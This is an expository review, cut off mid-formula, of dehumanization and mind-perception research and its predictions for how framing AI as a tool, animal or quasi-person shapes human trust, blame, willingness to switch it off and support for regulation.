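# Portraying AI as a machine, an animal or a person: effects on trust, blame, shutdown and regulation

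## Two ways of denying humanness

People often describe artificial intelligence (AI) systems by likening them to something more familiar. For example, a company might use a chatbot to answer customers, book their appointments and pay out refunds. The company's manual may describe the chatbot as a tool that processes requests and has no feelings or aims of its own. A newspaper columnist may describe it as an animal with urges that it can neither examine nor restrain. An advertisement may give it a first name and present it as a colleague who likes to help. All three texts describe the same software, but they use different framings, which are ways of describing something that emphasize some of its features and leave others in the background.

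A mechanistic framing describes an AI as a tool or machine that works without feeling, warmth or purposes of its own. An animalistic framing describes it as a creature that has drives or feelings but lacks human reason, morality and self-control. A quasi-person framing describes it as a companion, colleague or other being with some human mental qualities but not the full status of a person. Any of these framings might affect four oversight attitudes: how far people trust the system, whom they blame when it causes harm, how willing they are to switch it off, and whether they support regulation. Researchers have tested the animalistic framing least, so much of the argument about it has to rest on inference.

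Machines and animals also figure in older social psychology research on dehumanization, or how people come to regard other people as less than fully human. Psychologists once studied dehumanization mainly in connection with war, genocide and ethnic hatred, but since about 2000 they have treated it as something more ordinary. *A Process Account of Dehumanization* (Vaes, Dapor and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a matter of degree. An observer can deny someone a little humanness without disliking them or literally taking them for an animal or an object. This theory concerns judgments about people, so extending it to software, which hardly anyone takes for human, requires separate evidence.

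### Haslam's model

In *Dehumanization* (2006), the psychologist Nick Haslam pointed out that most writers on the subject had never defined humanness, the quality that dehumanized people supposedly lack. The cases in the literature seemed to have little in common. Some writers use the word "dehumanizing" for propaganda that likens an ethnic group to apes or vermin. Critics of modern medicine use it when they object that hospitals treat patients like faulty equipment. It is not obvious that both groups mean the same thing by it.

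Haslam argued that people have two ideas of humanness. The first is based on uniquely human traits, which separate humans from animals and include civility, refinement, moral sensibility, self-control and rationality. The second is based on human nature traits, which people regard as typical of human beings or central to being one. These include emotion, warmth, curiosity, openness, a will of one's own and a certain depth. The two lists can differ because a trait can be central to humans without distinguishing them from animals. Haslam's example is that wings are central to being a bird but don't reliably distinguish birds from other creatures. Curiosity may likewise be central to being human without being unique to humans.

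To check that ordinary people draw this distinction, Haslam and four coworkers ran three studies in which participants rated whether personality traits apply only to humans and whether they are aspects of human nature. In every study, the average ratings on the two questions were either unrelated or negatively related, whereas they should have been positively related if people had a single idea of humanness. Haslam's group gives an example of each combination in *Human, or Less than Human?*, an In-Mind article for general readers. People see imagination as both unique to humans and part of human nature, politeness as unique to humans only, curiosity as part of human nature only, and timidity as neither.

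Participants also believed that the two kinds of trait have different origins. They saw human nature traits as inborn, widespread, found in every culture and present early in life. They saw uniquely human traits as late to develop and less widely shared, which fits the idea that people acquire them through upbringing and schooling. These findings describe folk beliefs and don't show whether, for example, chimpanzees really lack morality.

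The contrast with animals follows directly from the definition of uniquely human traits. The contrast with machines needs a further claim, because typically human traits aren't defined by comparison with machines. Haslam claims that the traits people consider most central to humanity are also ones they think machines lack. Haslam, Kashima and colleagues (2008), in *Subhuman, inhuman, and superhuman*, later found some support for this beyond the English-speaking world. They asked people in Australia, China and Italy which mental capacities set humans apart from animals, robots and supernatural beings. In all three countries, people distinguished humans from the nonhumans along two dimensions that closely resembled Haslam's two kinds of trait.

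Two ideas of humanness give two ways of denying it. Animalistic dehumanization denies people uniquely human traits and likens them to animals. Mechanistic dehumanization denies them human nature traits and likens them to objects or automata. Haslam linked each form to different perceptions and reactions.

| | Animalistic dehumanization | Mechanistic dehumanization |
|---|---|---|
| How the person appears | Coarse, childlike, amoral, ruled by appetite | Cold, rigid, passive, interchangeable with others |
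| What the observer feels | Disgust and contempt | Indifference |
| Where the observer places the person | Below other humans | At a distance from them |
| How the observer explains the person's behavior | By desires and instincts | By outside causes, with little mention of intentions |
| Typical settings | Ethnic conflict, disability | Medicine, technology |

The emotions matter because they go with different treatment. According to Haslam, disgust arises when something reminds people of their own animal nature, and the treatment that goes with it degrades and humiliates, often through the body. Haslam cites the forced nakedness of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, the American-run prison in Iraq. An indifferent observer, who sees no inner life in a person, has no particular wish to shame them and just uses or processes them. The complaint about medicine is that staff follow an efficient standard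 procedure and pay no attention to what the patient is going through, which they can do without feeling any hostility.

Haslam drew these emotional and behavioral links from earlier writing and from theory. In 2006 the trait ratings were backed by data, but the pairing of disgust with one form and indifference with the other was a proposal. Haslam also notes that the two forms can occur together. They rest on independent dimensions, so an observer can deny someone both refinement and feeling, and Haslam gives violent pornography as an example.

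Haslam thought animalistic dehumanization was mostly about how people see an outgroup, a group they do not belong to. The mechanistic form also occurs between individuals. Undergraduates in the trait studies credited themselves with more human nature traits than the average student, but not with more uniquely human traits. They seem to have seen other students as slightly more robotic than themselves, but no more like animals.

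Comparing someone to an animal does not always deny their humanness. Haslam, Holland and Stratemeyer (2016), in *Intergroup metaphors*, note that lovers give each other animal names, that "eagle eyes" is praise, and that a mouse and a lion stand for opposite qualities. An animalistic framing of an AI system must therefore present it as having drives or feelings but lacking reason and restraint, so calling it an owl is not enough.

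### Artists, businesspeople, animals and automata

If the model is right, people should link a group to animals or to machines depending on which traits they think it lacks, even when they have nothing against the group. Loughnan and Haslam (2007), in *Animals and androids*, tested this with artists and businesspeople, two groups that few people despise. They expected participants to see artists as imaginative and spirited but short on restraint, and therefore to link them with animals. They expected participants to see businesspeople as rational and self-controlled but unemotional and conforming, and therefore to link them with automata.

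People asked outright whether accountants resemble robots probably wouldn't answer seriously. Loughnan and Haslam instead used the go/no-go association task, which Brian Nosek and Mahzarin Banaji introduced in 2001. Words or pictures appear one at a time, and the participant presses a key for anything that belongs to either of two target categories (the signals) and does nothing for the rest (the noise). This should be easier when the participant already associates the two target categories with each other. In an example from Millisecond, a company that distributes software for such tests, people who separate signals from noise more accurately when the targets are "fruit" and "good" than when they are "fruit" and "bad" have a positive association with fruit.

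The usual score is a sensitivity measure called d-prime:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of signals for which the participant correctly pressed the key, F is the share of noise items for which they pressed it by mistake, and z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. Subtracting z(F) prevents a person who presses for everything from earning a good score. In an invented example, a participant presses for 84 percent of signals and 16 percent of noise items when the targets are artists and animals, which gives a d′ of about 2. When the targets are artists and automata, the same participant presses for 69 percent of signals and 31 percent of noise items, which gives a d′ of about 1. This participant therefore associates artists more strongly with animals than with automata.

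The results were as predicted. Haslam reports that participants associated artists more with human nature traits than with uniquely human ones, and more with animals than with automata. The pattern reversed for businesspeople. Participants also associated uniquely human traits more with automata than with animals, and human nature traits more with animals than with automata. In the In-Mind article, the group places police with businesspeople on the robotic side, and children with artists on the animal side.

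The last result, about traits, is the most relevant to AI. It suggests that people already associate automatons with reason and self-control, and animals with feeling, before anyone mentions a particular product. So while a mechanistic framing makes a system seem less warm, it may also make it seem more competent. But the experiment measured only how readily people associate these ideas. Participants didn't believe that artists were animals or have to decide how to treat an artist.

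### Agency and experience

Haslam asked what people deny to other humans, while researchers on mind perception ask which mental capacities people attribute to anything, human or not. They study these judgments whether or not they are correct. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, asked whether the judgments fall along a single scale from less mind to more.

The researchers surveyed 2,040 people online, who completed 2,399 questionnaires. The questionnaires covered 13 characters, including an adult man and woman, a baby, a fetus, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, a frog, a family dog, a chimpanzee, God, and Kismet, a sociable robot. Each questionnaire dealt with one question, such as which of two characters is better able to feel pain, and respondents answered it for all 78 possible pairs. Eighteen of the questions concerned mental capacities.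 The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that identifies which ratings rise and fall together.

The ratings fell into two clusters. Experience, the perceived capacity to feel, included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. Agency, the perceived capacity to plan, decide and control oneself, included self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. Experience accounted for 88 percent of the variation in the ratings and agency for 8 percent, so one scale would have captured most of the differences, and the case for a second depends on what it adds.

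Adult humans scored high on both experience and agency. The dog and the chimpanzee had a good deal of experience but clearly less agency than an adult. The robot, Kismet, had very little experience and some agency, though far less than an adult. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, also note that people see more agency in adult humans than in robots. God was the character with much agency and little experience. People found the robot lacking in both, above all in experience, so it was not quite the opposite of the dog. Kismet was also the only robot in the study, shown to volunteers nearly two decades ago, and it could not hold a conversation as a chatbot now does.

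Gray and colleagues also asked for personal judgments, which distinguished the two dimensions more sharply. When people judged which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a death, their answers correlated strongly with agency (0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match) and only weakly with experience (0.22). Judgments of which character it would be more painful to harm correlated much more strongly with experience (0.85) than with agency (0.26). The researchers linked these results to an old distinction between moral agents, who can do right or wrong, and moral patients, to whom others can do right or wrong. Wanting to save a character from destruction correlated with both dimensions.

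These correlations are a first hint of how perceived mind might shape attitudes to oversight, since punishment is close to blame, and saving something from destruction is at least related to refusing to switch it off. But each correlation rests on only 13 data points, one per character, and the characters differ in many ways besides their perceived minds. The harm question is also related to moral consideration, the belief that how something is treated matters for its own sake, but it doesn't quite measure it, since a person might hate to hurt a dog for other reasons.

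### How the pairs fit together

Agency closely resembles Haslam's uniquely human traits, and experience resembles the human nature traits. Haslam's group draws this parallel in the In-Mind article, where agency separates humans from animals and experience separates them from robots. In *Perception of mind and dehumanization*, Morera, Quiles and colleagues (2018) reason that people should therefore associate groups they see as low in agency with animals and groups they see as low in experience with machines, but their data only partly supported this.

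The fit is approximate. The survey grouped pride and embarrassment under experience, but dehumanization researchers usually count embarrassment among the emotions that people reserve for humans. The survey's 18 capacities also did not include warmth or curiosity, which are prominent among the human nature traits. If people see little experience in a chatbot, they doubt that it can feel pain or joy, but this does not necessarily mean they find it cold or incurious.

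The mapping is easy to get wrong because "agency" has two meanings. Haslam lists "individual agency" among the human nature traits, the ones that machines lack, and Vaes and colleagues still list agency there in 2026. Haslam means having a will of one's own, so that one's behavior is more than the effect of outside causes and one is not interchangeable with the next person. In the mind perception sense, Gray and colleagues mean planning, thinking and self-control, which correspond mostly to the uniquely human traits, the ones that animals lack. The refund chatbot might have much of the second kind of agency and none of the first, because it follows its instructions without error and any copy could replace it. Unless noted otherwise, "agency" here means the capacity to plan, decide and control oneself.

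Research on stereotypes adds a third pair, warmth and competence. According to Fiske, Cuddy and Glick (2007), in *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, people who meet a stranger need to know whether the stranger means well (warmth) and can act on those intentions (competence). These are also the two main dimensions along which people judge social groups. Li, Leidner and Castano (2014), in *Toward a Comprehensive Taxonomy of Dehumanization*, combine all three pairs in one scheme, grouping competence with agency and the uniquely human traits, and warmth with experience and human nature.

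These three schemes overlap but describe different things. Warmth and competence describe what others intend toward us and how well they can carry out those intentions. Agency and experience describe what kind of mind something has, and Haslam's lists describe what makes someone human. A guard dog can feel pain and fear, and so have plenty of experience, while showing a burglar no warmth.

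## What the model predicts for tools, animals and quasi-persons

A company that describes its chatbot as a tool may change how much agency or experience customers see in it. That change in perception would then have to affect whether customers trust the chatbot, blame it, would switch it off or want it regulated. Most of the evidence for this second step comes from judgments about people, animals and a few unusual characters such as God and a robot. Applying that evidence to AI also requires assuming that giving human traits to a machine has the opposite effect to denying them to a person.

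### Four kinds of perceived mind

An AI system can seem to have little or much agency, and little or much experience, so there are four combinations.

| | Little agency | Much agency |
|---|---|---|
| Little experience | Tool | Self-directing machine without feeling |
| Much experience | Animal | Quasi-person |

A mechanistic framing portrays the system as a tool, an animalistic framing portrays it as an animal, and a quasi-person framing portrays it as having some agency and some experience, but less of each than a human adult.

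These three portrayals leave out the machine that plans and pursues goals but feels nothing, although some experiments on support for regulation include it. Such machines are familiar from films about cold, calculating computers. *Moral Typecasting* (Gray and Wegner, 2009) also places the robot and God from the mind survey in this category.

Haslam's machine also resembles the self-directing machine, since the businesspeople whom participants linked with automata seemed to have reason and self-control but little emotion. To see something as a tool, an observer has to deny it both kinds of trait. Research on people who seem robotic is therefore a better guide to the self-directing machine than to the tool. The effect of a mechanistic framing could also depend on which machine readers picture. Those who think of a toaster will see neither agency nor experience, while those who think of a chess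 computer may see a good deal of agency.

The simplest predictions come from the mind survey, which linked punishment with agency, and reluctance to cause harm with experience. On this basis, people would be expected to blame the two systems on the right of the grid and hesitate to hurt the two at the bottom. *Features of moral consideration for artificial intelligences* also derives predictions about AI from these two links. However, Gray and colleagues found that the wish to save a character from destruction correlated with both agency and experience, as did liking a character, wanting to make it happy and believing it had a soul. These correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.72. People may therefore be more inclined to protect a system, as well as to blame it, when they see it as having agency.

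### Doers and sufferers

In the grid, a quasi-person can have plenty of both agency and experience. Gray and Wegner argue that people struggle to see both in the same party in moral situations. People tend to see each party as either a doer or a sufferer, such as the thief and the victim in a theft. Their hypothesis, moral typecasting, is that a doer seems less able to suffer, and a sufferer seems less able to do right or wrong. This should apply to good deeds as well as bad ones.

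Seven sets of studies tested the idea. In one, participants imagined 14 people stepping on broken glass, including the Dalai Lama, the serial killer Ted Bundy, an orphan and a network administrator. The more blame or praise a person deserved, the less pain participants expected them to feel (a correlation of −0.67). In another, participants considered two men who stole a car together, one of whom had been born less sensitive to pain. They held that man slightly more responsible, with an average rating of 4.41 on a scale where 4 meant no difference and 7 meant he was definitely more responsible. When participants had to divide pain-causing pills between pairs of people, they gave more to the Dalai Lama and Mother Teresa than to a teacher and a radiology technician. "With all he's done, I figure he can take the pain," one participant said of the Dalai Lama.

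The most useful of these studies for AI separates moral agency from agency in general. Half the participants read that Jeffrey talked Michael into leaving a restaurant without paying, and the other half read that he talked Michael into booking certain flights. Jeffrey seemed more deliberate than Michael in both stories, but participants thought he would feel less pain than Michael from a fall only if they had read the restaurant story. If the result carries over to AI, an assistant that cheats a hotel might seem less capable of suffering, but planning a trip well will not have that effect.

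These predictions may not carry over to AI, because most of the studies asked participants to compare two people side by side, and someone reading about an AI system usually has no second system to compare it with. Gray and Wegner chose this method partly because pretests had shown that some effects were harder to detect without a comparison. FORRT's *Moral typecasting*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication, in the Many Labs 2 project of 2018. Participants there held an adult who harmed a baby more responsible than a baby who harmed an adult, by 0.95 standard deviations compared with 0.80 in the original. Few people would have doubted this result, and the project did not test the more surprising half of the theory, that doers seem to feel less.

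Khamitov, Rotman and Piazza (2016), in *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents*, dispute typecasting's implication that people credit wrongdoers with more agency. In their first study, 60 Americans read about a man who either mugged people, gave to charity or worked in retail. They then rated him on mental capacities taken from the mind survey, such as making plans and working toward goals. Across this and five further studies, one of them about a corporation, people credited harmful agents with less agency than neutral or kind ones.

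The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. As Khamitov and colleagues point out, Gray and Wegner measured agency mainly by asking about intention, blame and praise. People can blame someone for an impulsive act without thinking they reason well, and may even judge them more harshly because their lack of self-control makes them a continuing threat. Low agency reduces blame in other cases, such as when the offender is mentally impaired. So when an AI system does something wrong, people might blame it more while thinking less of its judgment. In the grid, people could start to see a quasi-person that caused harm as an animal.

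### Predictions for the four attitudes

The table applies these findings to the four oversight attitudes. "Clear" means a prediction follows from the evidence on perceived mind, even if no one has confirmed it for AI. "Ambiguous" means that the evidence supports more than one prediction or that the prediction depends on something the grid leaves out.

| | Tool | Animal | Quasi-person | Self-directing machine without feeling |
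|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Ambiguous | Low (clear) | Ambiguous | Ambiguous |
| Blame on the system itself | Little (clear) | Little (ambiguous) | Considerable (ambiguous) | Most (clear) |
| Willingness to switch it off | High (clear) | Low (ambiguous) | Low (clear) | High (ambiguous) |
| Support for regulation | Ambiguous | Ambiguous | Ambiguous | High, if it seems dangerous |

Trust is hard to predict because people can rely on something without seeing any mind in it, as most do with a kitchen scale. Agency should make a system seem more competent, but it also lets the system pursue its own aims. Experience should make it seem warmer, but can be unsettling in a machine. *Development of the Beliefs in Human Nature Uniqueness Scale* (Giger, Piçarra and colleagues, 2024) reviews several experiments on this, including those in *Feeling robots and human zombies*. People were uneasy about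 machines that seemed to feel, but not about machines that seemed to plan and act. The grid gives a clear answer only for the animal, since few people would hand an important task to something without reason or self-control.

A tool has neither kind of perceived mind, so the model predicts that people will blame those who made or used it. The self-directing machine has agency but no apparent capacity to suffer, so typecasting theory makes it the clearest example of a doer among the four. A quasi-person should attract blame for its agency, but the car theft study suggests that its sensitivity would count in its favor.

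The model predicts that people will be less willing to switch a system off the more experience they perceive in it. This is less certain because the survey questions were about harming and destroying a character, and switching a machine off may seem closer to putting it to sleep. The prediction is also unclear for the self-directing machine, which cannot suffer but does have agency, because wanting to save a character from destruction also went with agency.

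The animal column is the least secure, because researchers have tested the animal framing of AI least and the evidence about people conflicts with the evidence about dogs. In the mind survey, respondents rated animals low in agency, and low agency went with milder punishment. Vasiljevic and Viki, in *Dehumanization, moral disengagement, and public attitudes to crime and punishment*, report the opposite pattern for sex offenders. Members of the public rated how well words such as "beast", "creature" and "person" described rapists or child abusers. The more they likened offenders to animals, the longer the sentences they recommended and the less they supported rehabilitation. In a later study, participants who likened offenders to animals more strongly were also more willing to support violence against them, including castration.

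These are correlations, and people who already want a harsh sentence may use words like "beast". Vasiljevic and Viki also describe an experiment by Myers and colleagues (2004) that varied the language. More mock jurors chose the death penalty after reading a victim impact statement that dehumanized the defendant, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions*, Brennan, Enock and Over (2024) asked 100 people to judge the perpetrators in five accounts of violent crime. The less refined, rational, moral and civilized the perpetrators seemed, the harsher the punishment participants wanted. These ratings accounted for about 27 percent of the variation in punishment, and ratings of human nature traits such as warmth and depth accounted for 21 percent. This is a further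 problem for the model, because the results should have differed more if each kind of trait had its own consequences. Later studies in the same paper suggest that people were responding to whether a trait was desirable rather than whether it was human.

How people react to an AI portrayed as an animal may therefore depend heavily on whether the animal is pleasant. Readers may want to protect a chatbot that a columnist compares to a frightened puppy but destroy one compared to a rabid dog, even though both animals have feelings and lack self-control.

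Attitudes to regulation are the hardest to predict, because neither agency nor experience measures danger, and the mind survey had no question about whether anyone should control its characters. People have a reason to want limits on a capable system that seems hostile, but they may see less need for them if it seems benevolent. Someone who thinks an AI can suffer may also want laws, but to protect the AI rather than to protect people from it. People with either aim could answer "yes" to a survey question about whether the government should regulate AI more strictly. The model comes closest to a firm prediction for the self-directing machine, which could be dangerous and gives people little reason for sympathy.

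### A household robot injures a visitor

Suppose a household robot is carrying a tray through a crowded hallway during a party and knocks over a visitor, who breaks a wrist. The owner could describe what happened in four ways.

In the first version, the robot is an appliance and one of its sensors failed. The guests will probably ask who built it and whether the owner maintained it. Nobody should mind switching it off, and if they want new rules, they will think of product testing.

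In the second, a loud noise startled the robot and it bolted. It now seems to have felt fear and been unable to restrain itself. The model predicts that the guests will place most of the blame on the owner for letting it loose in a crowd, as the law often does with keepers of animals. Some might feel sorry for the robot. Others might want to get rid of it, as people do with a dog that has bitten someone. The grid does not predict which reaction would be stronger.

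The owner might instead say that the robot is called Robin, was hurrying to help with the drinks and feels terrible about the accident. Some of the blame should then fall on Robin for not being more careful. But switching Robin off would feel unkind, particularly to anyone who believes Robin is sorry.

Finally, the owner might say the robot had calculated that pushing past the visitor would save four seconds. This version should produce the most blame and the least pity. It also gives the guests the strongest reason to want legal limits on such machines, because other robots might make the same calculation.

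Typecasting also predicts that the circumstances of the accident affect how people see the robot. If a guest had kicked Robin a minute earlier, Robin would be a sufferer as well as a doer, and the others should blame it less. If the injured visitor were a small child, the robot might look more like a doer under any of the four descriptions. Gray and Wegner found something similar when 76 participants read about David, a science teacher on a train that terrorists had boarded. The passengers fought back, and participants held David more responsible for the revolt when he shared a compartment with an orphan than when he shared it with a decorated Red Cross pilot (2.46 against 2.07 on a four-point scale). A simpler explanation is that participants credited the pilot with the revolt when the pilot was present.

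The four versions of the robot story also differ in what caused the injury, which ranges from an accident, such as a broken sensor, to a choice, such as pushing past someone to save time. Unless an experiment keeps the cause the same and changes only how the robot is portrayed, it cannot show whether people are responding to the kind of mind or to the facts of the case.

### Does adding humanness reverse taking it away?

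All these predictions assume that people attribute humanness to machines along the same two dimensions they use when denying it to other people. In *Dimensions of Anthropomorphism*, Złotowski, Strasser and Bartneck (2014) tested this with NAO, a small humanoid robot. If the assumption holds, making the robot emotional should raise its ratings on human nature traits, making it intelligent should raise its ratings on uniquely human traits, and both changes should make it seem more humanlike.

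Participants hosted a quiz based on the television show *Jeopardy!* and read NAO five clues. An experimenter behind a curtain controlled the robot. For half the participants it answered every question correctly, and for the rest it gave plausible wrong answers taken from IBM's Watson computer. The researchers also varied whether the robot showed emotion. The emotional robot raised its hands and made sounds such as "Yippee" when told it was right, and lowered its head with an "Ohh" when told it was wrong. The unemotional robot said "OK" either way and moved its hands at random, so that it would be about as lively as the emotional one.

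The analysis covered 35 people. As intended, the emotional robot seemed more capable of emotion and the robot with the right answers seemed more intelligent. The two manipulations had very different effects on how human the robots seemed.

| Average rating | Unemotional | Emotional | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human nature traits (1 to 7) | 2.08 | 2.77 | 2.47 | 2.44 |
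| Uniquely human traits (1 to 7) | 3.11 | 2.92 | 2.82 | 3.18 |
| Humanlikeness (1 to 5) | 1.86 | 2.51 | 2.34 | 2.09 |

Emotion raised human nature ratings and overall humanlikeness, the only statistically significant differences in the table. Intelligence raised neither, and it did not significantly raise uniquely human ratings, although their average moved in the predicted direction. The results therefore supported half of the model. Złotowski and colleagues concluded that attributing humanness may not simply be the reverse of dehumanization, and urged other robotics researchers to be careful about borrowing from dehumanization research.

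The study had about nine people in each of its four conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of intelligence and was too small to establish whether there are two dimensions. Ratings on the two lists of traits correlated at 0.55, meaning that people who gave the robot more of one kind of trait tended to give it more of the other. Statistical models with one and two dimensions both fitted the data badly.

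The list of uniquely human traits may have been a poor measure for a robot. It consisted of broadminded, humble, organized, polite, thorough, cold, conservative, hard-hearted, rude and shallow. None of these means intelligent or rational, and there is no obvious reason why a robot that knows more about the European Union (the quiz category) should seem humbler or more polite. "Cold" is a particular problem because people who call an accountant cold mean that the accountant could be warm and isn't, but people who call a robot cold may just mean that it is a machine. Their answer still counts toward the robot's humanness. "Hard-hearted" and "shallow" have the same defect. This may be one reason participants rated the robot higher on uniquely human traits than on human nature traits in every condition.

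Złotowski and colleagues offer two explanations of their own. The first is that the less intelligent robot still showed a good command of language, because even its wrong answers made sense. The second is that people may expect robots to be intelligent, so they learn little from a correct answer about how human the robot is. The second explanation would fit Haslam's model, and emotion would then count for more because robots seem to lack it.

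The reversal may also fail because people and machines start from different points. Observers normally take a person's humanness for granted, and dehumanization removes part of it. They attribute little humanness to machines to begin with, and participants in the three-country study by Haslam and colleagues gave robots few human nature traits. Calling a robot unfeeling therefore only repeats what most readers already think, while calling a person unfeeling denies them something they could reasonably expect from others.

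Attributing feelings to a machine can also provoke resistance. According to the research that Giger and colleagues review, signs of emotion in a robot can seem to threaten what makes humans distinctive, though most people presumably welcome the same signs in a colleague who had seemed robotic. People differ in how firmly they reserve traits like emotion for humans. Giger and colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure this in seven studies with 1,044 Portuguese participants, and found that its scores were related to negative attitudes toward robots.

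The effect of a framing should depend on what people already believe about the system. Calling a refund chatbot a tool may change nothing, because few customers thought it had feelings. Calling a companion app a tool could have a large effect on users who regard the app as a friend.

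## Objections to the dehumanization research and the replies

Psychologists disagree about what the dehumanization research behind these predictions has shown. Critics suspect that many of its measures detect dislike, which researchers then misread as a denial of humanness. If the critics are right, people might react differently to a robot described as an animal than to one described as an appliance only because they find one description more pleasant.

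In *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis* (2019), the psychologist Harriet Over disputed the claims that people see the victims of violence between groups as similar to animals or objects, and that seeing them this way weakens a natural reluctance to hurt them.

### Spite, cunning and other human faults

Haslam's lists of human traits are mostly flattering. Over points out that spite, jealousy and disloyalty are just as distinctly human, and that people readily attribute them to groups they hate. Nazi propagandists called Jews parasites and worms, but in the same texts also called them swindlers, thieves and deceivers. People also treat their victims as human when they accuse them of treason or humiliate them in public to warn others. Over concludes that people often attack a group because of human qualities they see in it, so encouraging them to think about the group's humanity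 could backfire.

Another objection is that comparing people to animals or machines does not always demean them. Rwandan propagandists called Tutsis snakes, but American revolutionaries put a rattlesnake on a flag to represent themselves. Calling an athlete a machine can be praise. Calling a group of people pandas would be strange but not very insulting, even though pandas are no more human than rats. Over argues that each comparison carries its own message. "Louse" suggests that people are dirty, threatening, low in status and all alike. A comparison can also suggest how to treat people, such as putting them to work if they are called oxen or killing them if they are called cockroaches.

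Over also warns that associating two things is different from thinking them alike. A rat can learn that a gray square signals food without trying to eat the square. The same caution applies to the finding that people associate artists with animals and businesspeople with automata.

These objections matter for AI because an AI that seems partly human can also seem malicious. Users would probably be quicker to switch off a chatbot that seems to hold grudges than one that only processes refunds, even though the first seems to have a more human mind.

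### The experiments of Enock and colleagues

In *No convincing evidence outgroups are denied uniquely human characteristics*, Enock, Flavell and colleagues (2021) tested Over's argument about traits. They first asked 30 people how much each of 60 traits applied to humans compared with other species, robots and angels. Scores ran from −50 (applies only to the other category) to +50 (applies only to humans).

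| Trait | Humans compared with other species | Humans compared with robots |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 5.8 | 37.6 |
| Curious | 0.6 | 32.2 |
| Rational | 23.3 | 0.4 |
| Refined | 27.0 | 7.3 |
| Civilized | 31.3 | 31.8 |
| Moral | 27.1 | 33.1 |
| Spiteful | 25.7 | 37.0 |
| Jealous | 23.4 | 40.6 |

Participants considered spite and jealousy about as distinctively human as civility and morality. When they compared humans with angels, almost all of the twenty traits they considered most human were undesirable.

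The first four rows nevertheless fit Haslam's model well. Warmth and curiosity distinguish humans from robots but hardly from animals, while rationality and refinement distinguish humans from animals but hardly from robots. Civility and morality distinguish humans from both animals and robots, although Haslam lists them among the traits that animals lack. Describing an AI as a machine might therefore make it seem less moral as well as less warm.

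Enock and colleagues then ran seven experiments, each with 130 people. In three, supporters and opponents of Brexit rated both camps. In two, right-wing Britons who had voted for Brexit rated UK nationals and immigrants. In the last two, people who had never served a prison sentence rated people with and without criminal convictions. The team chose these outgroups because earlier researchers had reported that people dehumanize them.

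The four experiments on immigrants and criminals separated humanness from desirability most thoroughly. The traits were chosen by comparing humans with other species in two experiments and with robots in the other two.

| | Desirable | Undesirable |
|---|---|---|
| Human, not animal | Cultured, open-minded, civilized, sophisticated, knowledgeable | Corrupt, controlling, arrogant, superficial, bitter |
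| Shared with animals | Energetic, trusting, curious, genuine, calm | Uncultured, unrefined, unsophisticated, stupid, inflexible |
| Human, not robotic | Generous, open-minded, warm, kind, moral | Jealous, selfish, stingy, impulsive, bitter |
| Shared with robots | Efficient, disciplined, helpful, calm, capable | Inflexible, submissive, cold, passive, uncultured |

Another 30 people rated how desirable the traits were. Within each row, the desirable and undesirable traits were about equally human. The human traits were also about as desirable, or undesirable, as the shared traits they were paired with.

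Participants rated their own group higher on desirable traits and the outgroup higher on undesirable ones, whether or not the traits were distinctly human. The one exception was that their ratings of immigrants and UK nationals did not differ significantly on the undesirable traits shared with robots. If participants had been denying the outgroup humanness, they should have rated it lower on the distinctly human traits, both good and bad, but not on the traits shared with nonhumans.

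Enock and colleagues' results may still show a little of the claimed effect. When they combined the two experiments that used animal comparisons, participants rated their own group higher overall on both human and shared traits, and the gap seems to have been larger for the human ones. They don't count this as support for Haslam's model, which predicts no gap on shared traits. The effect was also small, accounting for about 4 percent of the relevant variation, compared with 32 percent for the pattern of favoring one's own group.

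A bigger difference remained on the "ascent of man" scale, a row of silhouettes running from an ape-like ancestor to a modern human. Participants in all seven experiments placed the outgroup lower than their own group. In one Brexit experiment, they put their own camp at 90.7 out of 100 and the other at 70.0. This could mean that people deny others humanness in a way that trait ratings don't detect. But someone who dislikes a group may also place it closer to the apes as an insult.

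The experiments covered only groups that attract hostility, and Enock and colleagues accept that the results might differ for other groups. Few people feel such hostility toward household robots, so artists and businesspeople may be a closer parallel to these robots than immigrants or criminals are.

### The defenders' reply

Several researchers whose work Over had criticized replied in the same journal. They objected that Over was attacking a single "dehumanization hypothesis" that nobody holds. Psychologists have several theories, they wrote, and none implies that people dehumanize every outgroup or that dehumanization always leads to harm. The theories treat humanness as a matter of degree, so the researchers saw no conflict with evidence that people credit outgroups with some human traits. They also saw no conflict with people's love for their pets, and suggested that owners may treat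 pets well partly because they see them as human.

This is a fair account of Haslam's model, but Over (2021) replied that the theories share a flaw despite their differences. If a measure can't distinguish dehumanization from prejudice, adding that the effect is partial or occurs only in some settings doesn't help. Over asked the defenders to specify what results would prove them wrong. In *Commentary on Over (2021)*, Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021) argued that Over mostly attacked exaggerated claims but raised questions that the field needed to ask.

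Defenders of the research said they had never regarded every animal metaphor as dehumanizing. They added that most of the research concerns perception and thought, and deals with language only incidentally. This weakens Over's case against them, but it also makes the research less useful for AI, because framings of AI are usually verbal.

They also defended Haslam's two lists, citing the cross-cultural findings and the lists' match with agency and experience. Haslam had never claimed that the lists were complete, and the defenders doubted that comparisons with zombies or dolphins would reveal much about what people think is basic to being human.

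The defenders' most important claim was that humanness can be separated from dislike. They argued that words such as "spiteful" express a moral judgment and belong in a measure of humanness only if people consider them especially human compared with other traits. Ratings that Enock and colleagues published soon afterward suggest that several undesirable traits meet this condition. A better argument was that many researchers had already balanced good and bad traits in their studies. The defenders also cited work by Bruneau and coworkers in which dehumanization and dislike were only moderately correlated and each helped predict other attitudes.

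### Measuring humanness apart from liking

Vaes tested the defenders' claim in *Dehumanization after all* (2023), using the same 60 traits as Enock and colleagues. Two samples of 127 people in the UK rated how typical each trait was of UK nationals and of immigrants, how positive it was, and how human it was. One sample compared humans with other species, and the other compared them with robots.

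For each participant, Vaes calculated whether the traits they thought typical of a group were also the ones they thought most human. A partial correlation removed the influence of desirability:

r(TH·D) = [r(TH) − r(TD) × r(HD)] / √{[1 − r(TD)²] × [1 − r(HD)²]}

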